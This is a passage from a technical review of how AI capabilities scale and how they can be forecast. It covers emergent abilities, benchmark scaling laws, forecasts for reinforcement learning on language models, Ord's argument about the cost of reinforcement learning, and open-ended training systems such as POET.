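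*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a different objection, that a smooth measure may be of little use. In its example, models have to unscramble the letters of a word, and the share of exactly correct answers jumps with scale. The number of token changes needed to correct the answer improves steadily at first, as the mirage argument predicts, but then levels off. It also correlates poorly with the share of correct answers, so even a perfect forecast of one would be little help in predicting the other.

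Some jumps may reflect a real limit on what small models can compute. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A forecaster who knew that number could predict the jump. The jumps on MMLU or arithmetic may have a different cause.

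Chance may also affect when a jump appears. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that training runs with different random starting points can split into those that have an ability and those that lack it. A curve through one run at each model size could then show a sudden jump even if the proportion of runs with the ability rises gradually.

The mirage argument is convincing for tasks with long answers and strict marking, but it doesn't solve the forecaster's problem, because a useful measure has to change smoothly and also convert back into the score people care about. OpenAI's log pass rate did both, but only for problems that the smaller models sometimes solved.

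### How often benchmark scaling laws hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) had scores that lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, the score fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy, or showed no trend.

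The 39% is the share of tasks that one kind of formula fit well, not the share that were forecast successfully. A task with a sudden jump counts as irregular, although a sigmoid might fit it well once a few models are past the jump. A forecaster with only models from before the jump would still have had little basis for predicting it.

The results also depended on details of the experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared the results for ten of the tasks with those from a second research group and found clear differences in three. Scores on a common-sense quiz rose and fell in the first group's experiments, which offered fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in the second group's. On a set of yes/no questions, the second group's models showed no trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. Some of the tasks that seem to have no trend may therefore show one when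 tested on models with a wider range of losses.

The choice of text for measuring loss also affected which training data looked better, even though the models and their benchmark scores stayed the same. For one task, two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, seemed equally good as training data when the researchers measured loss on C4, but C4 seemed much better when they measured it on computer code. For another task, changing the text reversed which collection looked better.

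Lourie and colleagues caution that their data come from just two earlier projects and that better techniques may make such laws more reliable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to avoid choosing a formula. It trains a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. The method also worked on model families that were not in the network's training data. But an average error can be small even if the method misses the few tasks with large jumps.

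Choosing between training options is easier than forecasting a score, because only the order has to be right. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a test with 25 collections of training text. Measures based on the probability that very small models gave to correct answers could predict how the collections would rank as training data for a model with a billion parameters. The small models used 0.01% of the larger model's compute.

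### Upper limits of accuracy

Models with the same amount of pre-training (the initial phase of learning from text) can have very different benchmark scores because developers train them further in different ways. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore forecast the best score developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training, rather than the average. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid curve meant to lie above the scores of 98% of models at every level of pre-training compute. They used 98% rather than the single best score so that a few unusual models would not determine the curve.

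They collected about 5,000 existing results for openly available models and divided those on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each period and tested it on the next. If the limit had not moved, about 98% of the newer models should still have been below it. The table gives the estimated limits for a model with 10^24 FLOP of pre-training.

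| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated limit at 10^24 FLOP | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 82.8% | exceeded the earliest limit somewhat too often |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | limit held |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% | limit held |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | limit kept rising |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | limit held |
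| GPQA | advanced science questions | 42.4% | limit held |

On the four benchmarks where the limit held, the share of newer models below it was within 2 percentage points of 98%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a limit set far too high would have 100% of models below it, which is also within 2 points of 98%. Zhang and colleagues also report an error measure that lightly penalises limits that are too high. By this measure, the sigmoid's error on newer models was about a fifth smaller than that of a constant limit that ignored compute. Compute therefore helps predict the limit, but much of the accuracy comes from knowing the range of recent scores.

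They also evaluated about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the leaderboard. The leaderboard limits generally still held for these models, except in mathematics. In a separate fit based on model size and release date, the estimated limit for a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

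Mathematics scores depend heavily on what developers do after pre-training. Models with only pre-training were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. A forecast based on pre-training compute alone can therefore work for tests of knowledge but quickly become outdated for mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues tested each limit only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered. Their results show that some limits hold from one group of models to the next, but not that the fitted sigmoid predicts the scores of models trained with more compute than any in the data. OpenAI attempted that kind of prediction with GPT-4.

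### When the supply of text is limited

When compute increases a hundredfold, the Chinchilla rule requires ten times as much text, while Kaplan and colleagues' rule requires a little over three times as much. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods puts the best amount of text at 26.5 trillion tokens for a model with 1 trillion parameters and 292 trillion tokens for one with 10 trillion parameters.

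Developers have also trained models on far more text per parameter than the rule specifies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. The re-fitted formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model of that size trained on that much text, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. Such a model needs slightly more compute to train than Chinchilla, but it takes much less to run because it has only about a ninth as many parameters. The formula was fitted to models trained on different text, so these losses are only a rough guide.

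If the amount of text is fixed, even a model of unlimited size can't reach the floor, because the term for limited text remains. The two versions of the formula give these lowest possible losses:

| Training text | Original formula | Re-fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 1.77 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The curve would bend gradually before reaching such a limit. Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens and has already trained a model of the recommended size, about 750 billion parameters. By the re-fitted formula, ten times the compute would lower the loss by 0.023 if the supply of text could grow too, and by 0.020 if all the added compute went into a larger model. That difference is small, so the developer would have little warning that text had become the limit. The next tenfold increase would lower the loss by a further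 0.015 with more text, or 0.009 with only a larger model.

A real curve might bend sooner. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the runs had unusually high losses. All five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and the second tenfold increase in the example would bring the developer's model down to 0.2.

Developers can also train a model on the same text more than once. The Chinchilla formula assumes that each piece of text is used only once, although Chinchilla's own training went through Wikipedia more than three times. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared training on repeated text with training on paraphrases of it, using models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. On each benchmark, a single curve related loss to score across all the runs. If repetition or paraphrasing lowers the loss, scores should therefore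 improve as much as they would if new text had lowered it by the same amount, at least for small models.

On a graph of loss against compute, a model that is short of text looks much like one that is approaching the floor. If the loss falls when a developer trains the same model on more text of the same kind, the shortage of text was the limit.

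## Predicting reinforcement learning on language models

A shortage of text limits pre-training, but reinforcement learning can continue without new text because the model writes its own training material. The developer supplies only problems and a way to check the answers.

### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

Most developers use some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Khatri and colleagues started from a version in which each training step uses 48 mathematics problems. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per answer. A program compares each final result with the known solution and gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

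The software then subtracts the average reward for that problem from each answer's reward. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is −0.5, so each correct answer gets a value of 1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. Most versions also rescale these values. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the values. The updated model then answers the next problems.

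KataGo's training loop uses search to find better moves than the network would have picked. GRPO does not use search, so the model can only learn from differences among its own answers. If all 16 answers to a problem are correct or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will fail all 16 about 85% of the time. As training continues on a fixed set of problems, more of them become too easy to learn from, while the model rarely answers the hardest ones correctly. This is one reason to expect the pass rate to level off.

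### The sigmoid forecast

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how predictable reinforcement learning on language models is, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. They set aside 1,000 problems for validation, and every 100 training steps the model attempted each one 16 times. With 16,000 attempts, random error in the pass rate is at most about 0.004.

Khatri and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to these pass rates. Its three adjustable parameters are the ceiling A, the midpoint C_mid and the steepness B. They tried ceilings from 0.45 to 0.80 and midpoints up to 40,000 GPU-hours, and found the best B for each pair. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the problems, because the pass rate rises quickly and almost linearly during that period.

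In the longest run, they forecast the second 50,000 GPU-hours from the first, and the fitted ceiling was 0.645. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with a much larger model, and its forecast remained accurate until 45,000.

A power law did worse than the sigmoid on the long run. When fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem on every attempt. When the fit left out the results below 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late results alone, such as those from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, where the two formulas nearly coincide.

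The run stopped at 100,000 GPU-hours, so nobody has observed the ceiling itself. The curve had flattened near 0.65 by then, but it could still rise slowly with more training. Three runs of the same recipe gave estimated ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues use a margin of error of 0.02. That margin covers chance differences between runs, but not the possibility that the sigmoid is the wrong formula.

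The validation problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the validation pass rate was still rising. A forecast that is accurate for the validation pass rate can therefore be wrong about benchmark scores.

### How the training method changes the ceiling

Calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which shows how a small technical detail can limit a model. Developers use one program to generate answers quickly and another to update the parameters. The two programs round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between these probabilities, so small mismatches distort the update. Using higher precision for the last layer in both programs reduces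 the mismatch.

A different rule for limiting the probability ratio raised the ceiling by a large margin. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early improvement but also raised the ceiling. A developer who compared the options after a short run would have chosen the smaller batch and shorter answers and ended up with a worse model.

The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these runs reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Undoing the switch to higher precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although higher precision still helped the larger model. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the gain from higher precision in the original recipe will add the same amount to the ceiling of another.

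### Why early results say little about the ceiling

The original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so many of the first comparisons were short. Short runs make it hard to estimate a ceiling, as a simplified version of the sigmoid shows. With B = 1, the gain in pass rate is

gain = D / (1 + M/C)

where D is the total possible gain and M is the midpoint. Suppose that one method has D = 0.2 and M = 10,000 GPU-hours, and another has D = 0.4 and M = 21,000. The second method can eventually gain twice as much. The table gives both gains, with differences calculated before rounding.

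| GPU-hours | D = 0.2, M = 10,000 | D = 0.4, M = 21,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0182 | 0.0182 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.0333 | 0.0348 | 0.0014 |
| 8,000 | 0.0889 | 0.1103 | 0.0215 |
| 20,000 | 0.1333 | 0.1951 | 0.0618 |
| 100,000 | 0.1818 | 0.3306 | 0.1488 |

The curves agree exactly at 1,000 GPU-hours. At 2,000 they differ by 0.0014, about a third of the random error in a single measurement with 16,000 attempts. At 100,000 they differ by 0.15.

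When C is much smaller than M, the gain is approximately (D/M) × C. Early results therefore determine the ratio D/M but not D itself, and the ratio is almost the same for the two methods. More frequent measurements would reduce the random error, but the forecaster would still have to know B. If B is also unknown, a curve with the wrong ceiling can still fit the measurements if its steepness is slightly different.

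By 8,000 GPU-hours, the difference is about five times the random error. At that point, the first method has made 44% of its total gain and the second 28%. As a rough rule, a forecaster can't learn much about the ceiling from a run's results until the run is fairly close to its midpoint, which is also unknown in advance.

### A straight line before the curve bends

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided estimating a ceiling by replacing the sigmoid with a log-linear law, because most of their runs ended long before levelling off. Only the runs with the smallest of their four models contained enough information to fit a sigmoid's ceiling. The log-linear law has the same form as the Elo laws for games but describes a pass rate.

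They derived the law by approximating the sigmoid with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. At the midpoint, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀) per tenfold increase in compute, where B is the steepness, A is the ceiling and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. Because the slope depends on both B and A, a forecaster can't recover either from the line alone.

With B = 1, a line that touches the sigmoid at its midpoint initially stays close to it. At twice the midpoint compute, the sigmoid reaches 66.7% of its total gain and the line reaches 67.3%. At three times, the figures are 75% and 77%. At ten times, they are 91% and 108%, so the line has passed the ceiling. A test that only doubles the compute may therefore not distinguish the formulas.

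Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to benchmark scores from the first 200 steps, and each law accounted for over 99% of the variation in those scores on average. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

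The copy trained only on mathematics followed the log-linear law more closely. The other copy levelled off, and the log-linear forecast was too high by a growing amount. The sigmoid better predicted that copy's average score and its scores on two mathematics benchmarks and one planning benchmark. Which law worked better therefore depended on the training problems, even though both copies started from the same model.

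Forecasts of mathematics scores and of the average across benchmarks were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them. Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable, partly because those scores fluctuated more during training. This was a harder test than the one Khatri and colleagues used, since the benchmark problems didn't come from the training collection. Both tests covered little more than a doubling of compute, so neither supports a forecast for a tenfold increase.

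Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, propose a third formula, in which the reward rises slowly at first and then approaches its ceiling exponentially. They model the average reward as a weight on a spring in a thick liquid. Like a heavy weight, the reward takes time to get moving, because the procedure that adjusts the parameters carries over part of each previous adjustment. The formula accounted for at least 91% of the variation in training reward across three models.

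That is a good fit, but many smooth curves would fit a steady rise well, and the formulas give different predictions for what happens afterwards. Suppose an exponential and a sigmoid with B = 1 have the same ceiling and reach half of their gain at the same amount of compute. At ten times that compute, the exponential has 0.1% of its gain left and the sigmoid has 9%.

Another prediction of the spring model, which is easier to check, is that sampling more answers per problem should make the curve less noisy without changing its average path. Ghosh and colleagues found this approximately true for two group sizes. Khatri and colleagues had similarly found almost no change in the fitted curve when they varied the number of answers per problem between 8 and 32 but kept the total number of answers the same.

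### Forecasting from pre-training loss

All these formulas need results from the reinforcement learning run itself. Shen and colleagues asked whether a developer could forecast a run's outcome before starting it. Answering this with large language models would have required many expensive runs, so they used small language models that read and write chess moves.

The researchers trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human chess games. They then trained the models on examples of reasoning, written as sequences of possible moves, before using reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if it found every move of the solution. The main comparison covered 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, with four model sizes.

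Models with a lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and success had a magnitude of 0.93 after 10^16 FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after 10^20 FLOP, where 1 would mean that the models with lower loss always had higher success. Pre-training loss predicted a model's success after long reinforcement learning better than its success before reinforcement learning began.

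Pre-training also affected how fast the models improved. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added more to the pass rate of models pre-trained on more tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Larger models improved slightly faster than smaller ones trained on the same number of tokens. The pattern weakened on easy puzzles because the stronger models were already close to the maximum score.

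In principle, a developer could now extend the two-step forecast of benchmark scores (compute to loss, then loss to score) to models trained with reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues used this chain to calculate what share of a compute budget should go to reinforcement learning. The best share rose with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The calculated best scores closely matched those in the actual runs, but the researchers had fitted the law to the same runs, so the match is not an independent test.

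They checked the pattern on text by pre-training one model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematics. They then started reinforcement learning from 14 different points in its pre-training. Again, a lower loss led to a higher score and faster improvement. But all 14 versions shared the same design and source of text. As with other benchmark scores, the relationship may shift when a developer changes the pre-training data.

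### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues argued that it mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had. When they counted a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeded, the original models did as well as the trained ones or better. The same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that longer training led to solution strategies the original model had lacked.

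The disagreement matters for forecasting because, if training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the trained model can solve only problems that the original model can sometimes solve. This limit may not apply if training adds abilities.

Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 0.5%. Its average success rate is about 25%, but with 1,024 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen to 45%, but it can now solve only the first problem.

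Cheng and colleagues observed this pattern most often, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate on single attempts from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, the share solved within 1,024 attempts changed in opposite directions depending on whether the model was trained on mathematics alone or on both mathematics and code.

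Even the BoxNet result doesn't prove that the model learned something new. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 64%. In that case, the model could already solve the problem before training, but so rarely that it would usually fail all 1,024 attempts.

Final answers can also be misleading when a model gets many attempts. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common source of test problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts at each. Some of the original models' success on such tests may therefore come from luck or faulty reasoning. Xumeng Wen and colleagues showed that the comparison can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the answer.

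Cheng and colleagues therefore used a language model to sort solutions to 240 questions by their main strategy, with 16 solutions per question from each model. After training on mathematics, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 solutions to the same question. On one programming question, the original model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of 16 solutions.

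Sixteen solutions are too few to show that a strategy is new. A strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 solutions. Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which training only changes how often a language model picks each strategy from a fixed list. Training can then make a rare strategy common or suppress one that another task needs, so the mathematical model can account for both gains and losses. But it assumes that training never adds a strategy, which is the point in dispute.

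The effects of reinforcement learning are easier to see in chess, because researchers can calculate how likely a model is to play each legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also raised the probability of wrong moves more often on hard puzzles, which helps to explain why the models improved much more when given one attempt than when given 16.

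A move with a probability just below 5% would turn up in more than half of all sets of 16 attempts, so these results also fit the view that training makes rare successes common. The evidence for entirely new abilities is weaker than the evidence for this reweighting. But the distinction matters much less in practice when the original success rate is very low. A user who would need 10,000 attempts to get one correct answer, and has no way to recognise it, can't use the original model's ability. AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, shows that reinforcement learning can build great skill from almost nothing if the training is long enough.

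### Ord's argument about cost

Even if reinforcement learning has no fixed limit, it may become too expensive to continue. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that the early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap only because developers started with so little of it.

He begins with two graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. One shows the AIME score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows it against the compute used to answer. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

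Ord estimates that, at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later graph for o1 and its successor o3 supports this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. By his rule, ten times the reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as letting the model reason for three times as long.

The more reinforcement learning a developer already does, the more compute each further tenfold increase takes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. The table shows how a tenfold increase changes total training compute if pre-training stays the same.

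| Reinforcement learning before, relative to pre-training | After a tenfold increase | Total training compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 10 times | 5.5 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 9.2 |

A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025. Beyond that row, developers pay almost the full price of each tenfold increase. Ord therefore expected scaling reinforcement learning to produce one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which gains would no longer be cheap.

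Ord also estimates that a gain as large as that between successive GPT models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. This figure is much less certain. Ord assumes that a hundredfold increase in pre-training improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase in compute for answering, and cites Jones's experiments with Hex as one source. But Jones found that a tenfold increase in training was equivalent to about a fifteenfold increase in compute for answering, which implies a factor of 225 for a hundredfold increase in training. With that factor, Ord's method gives an increase in reinforcement learning of about 50,000 times. This would still be unaffordable for a developer whose reinforcement learning already costs as much as pre-training.

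Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The first point is hard to dispute, because Ord's slope comes from one company's graphs of one kind of exam. Khatri and colleagues' results support the second point. They found that some recipes were much more efficient than others, and their larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The chess results also suggest that better pre-training makes each tenfold increase in that compute more valuable, so the slope measured on o1 may not apply to later models.

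Better efficiency postpones the problem Ord describes but doesn't necessarily remove it. If the log-linear law holds, making training ten times as efficient adds as much to the score as a tenfold increase in compute. Matching a 10,000-fold increase in compute would take four such improvements. A method that raises the ceiling or the slope would help more.

Ord also concludes that most future gains from reasoning models will require more compute for each answer, and users pay for that compute every time. Epoch AI replies that the price of a given level of capability falls quickly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared what AI and people cost for the same tasks. On tasks that each model completes half the time, the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen across successive leading models. Progress also barely slowed when the researchers limited AI spending to a small fraction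 of the human cost.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains why the ratio matters. A model uses more compute on a larger task, just as a person would need more hours, so the extra compute alone doesn't make the model less economical than the person. Only a rising ratio would show that developers are getting better performance by making answers more expensive. The evidence counts against Ord's claim about the cost of using models but doesn't test his claim about the cost of training them.

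In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord later estimated that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and another tenfold after that. By his rule, this hundredfold increase would improve models about as much as letting them reason for ten times as long. He expected only a little slowing in the year of the discussion. Testing the estimate would require training curves that show absolute amounts of compute, which the leading developers rarely publish.

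## Agents trained on tasks that are generated without end

A model trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems learns less and less from them as it improves. A system that generates new tasks of suitable difficulty might keep improving for as long as it runs. Researchers have built several such systems and measured how long the improvement lasts.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system's products and tries to predict later ones. The products might be designs, game strategies or successive versions of an agent. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing only the products up to time t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is novel to this observer if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with

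E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here the observer stops learning at time t, and the system always goes on to produce something even harder to predict. The system is learnable if, for all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

In other words, a longer record makes any given product easier to predict. An open-ended system meets both conditions.

A television that shows random static fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned how the static is distributed, all later pictures are equally hard to predict. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that meet both conditions only for a limited period, such as a month of training.

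The first condition requires the error to keep rising, but not by any particular amount. Errors of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on would satisfy it, although they never reach 2. A system could therefore count as open-ended forever while its products became hardly any stranger, so a forecaster can't use the definition alone to predict how fast a system will improve.

### A definition based on useful information

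Zhu and Van Roy object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) that products can be novel and learnable without being better than earlier ones. They propose measuring how much an agent must know to perform as well as it does.

They work with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward that depends on chance and on unknown facts about its surroundings, θ. The bit-equivalent of an average reward ρ is the least information about θ that is enough to earn it:

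B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A that earn at least ρ on average

The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how much the choice of action depends on θ. An environment is open-ended if some agent's bit-equivalent, averaged over its first T steps, grows at least in proportion to T.

Many familiar problems fail this test. With 1,024 possible actions, 10 bits are enough to name the best one, so the amount worth learning is limited. A problem with infinitely many actions also fails if their rewards are unrelated, because the average bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of T.

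Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch, when on, changes the reward by an unknown amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Only about 16% of the switches are worth turning on, and learning the value of one more switch raises the achievable reward by about 0.08 on average.

An agent that considers only the first M switches can never use more than M bits. Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the agent acts on a random guess consistent with what it has seen, fails when applied to the whole row because it would turn on endless untested switches, which lose one point each on average. If an agent gradually considers more switches, its average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time, and Zhu and Van Roy prove that no agent's can grow faster.

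The environment remains open-ended even if the reward is only success or failure, but the success rate has to level off below 100% while the agent keeps acquiring useful information. The definition covers only bandit problems, in which actions don't change the environment, so it does not yet apply to robots or game-playing agents.

### How POET generates courses and trains walkers

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), a program from Uber AI Labs, generates obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged robots to cross them. A neural network with about 2,800 parameters controls each robot's hips and knees, using ten distance sensors and readings from its body. A robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

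*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes the first version. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker. Once a walker scores 200 on its own course, POET can copy that course with small random changes, such as stumps 0.2 units taller or gaps 0.4 units wider. It discards a new course if the score on it is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones. It keeps 20 courses active and removes the oldest to make room.

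POET trains each walker on its own course. It makes 512 randomly altered copies of the walker's network, scores them, and shifts the network's parameters towards the alterations that scored well. It also regularly tests walkers on each other's courses. If a walker from another course does better than the course's own walker, a copy of the better walker replaces it.

This gradual process produced skills that direct training did not. The researchers trained new walkers from scratch on three of POET's hard courses, five times per course, with the same training method. The new walkers' best scores on the three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of dangerous obstacles, which avoids the penalty for falling.

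Harder courses also took POET longer to solve. Courses in the lowest of three difficulty classes took an average of 638 iterations, or passes through the whole procedure, and those in the highest took 2,178. If the courses keep getting harder, POET should solve fewer new ones per iteration, even if it never runs out of them.

### Counting solved courses

Scores from different courses are hard to combine into one curve, so Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) count courses instead in *Enhanced POET*. Their measure, ANNECS (accumulated number of novel environments created and solved), has no maximum. A course counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy when tested against all the walkers from the run so far, and if some walker eventually solves it.

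Wang and colleagues ran the original POET and an improved version five times each for 60,000 iterations. The two versions' course counts rose at a similar rate at first. The original's levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the improved version's kept rising almost linearly and slowed only slightly after 30,000. VentureBeat gives the improved version's total as 175 courses, or about one every 340 iterations.

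The main difference is the course generator. The original describes a course with a few numbers, such as the range of stump heights. Heights change in steps of 0.2 and cannot exceed 5.0, so each end of the range has only 26 possible values. The improved version uses a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Random changes can add neurons and connections to this network, so in principle it can describe a landscape of any shape.

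Such landscapes have no list of stump heights to compare, so the improved version measures novelty by how the walkers perform. It ranks all current and past walkers on each course and treats a course as novel if the ranking is unusual. For example, a walker that holds one leg high comes last on flat ground but first among tall stumps.

When Wang and colleagues used this measure of novelty with the old generator, the courses were as varied and difficult as before, but producing them took 82% more computation. A new rule for moving walkers between courses also left the variety unchanged, and it used 20% less computation. Neither change widened the range of courses by itself, so the new generator is the most likely reason that the count kept rising.

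Another test suggests that the later courses were harder, and that the count did not rise only through trivial variations on the same course. The researchers took a difficult course from the beginning, the middle and the end of each of the five runs. They gave two standard training methods as much computation as POET had used on each course, and also tried raising the obstacles gradually from flat ground. These alternatives solved many of the early courses but did much worse than POET on the later ones.

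The slight slowdown after 30,000 iterations is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the extra training that walkers need on harder courses, and report that suitable new courses kept appearing, but they do not show the data. The slowdown might look sharper if the count were plotted against compute instead of iterations, because judging novelty requires testing a growing number of past walkers.

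### When the generator has nothing new to offer

Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended for a human observer. Random changes produce courses that are hard to foresee, but each change is small, so a course's ancestors are a good guide to its features. They expect POET to level off once its walkers can cross every terrain the generator can produce. After that, new courses require no new skills, and an observer trying to predict the walkers' abilities has nothing left to learn.

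The original POET seems to have stopped before it reached that point. According to Wang and colleagues, it gradually ran out of new kinds of course, which can happen while the most extreme courses remain unsolved. The improved generator can produce an unlimited number of landscapes, but the walker still has the same short legs, so Wang and colleagues expect the count to level off eventually, when there is nothing new the walker could physically cross.

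They see this as a limit of obstacle courses and argue that the algorithm could go on indefinitely in a richer world. Their results are consistent with that, since a better generator kept the count rising for at least three times as long. But the count would have looked the same if the new generator had only delayed a plateau.

### Games in XLand

POET pairs each walker with one course. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) instead wanted each agent to handle any task in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world they built at DeepMind.

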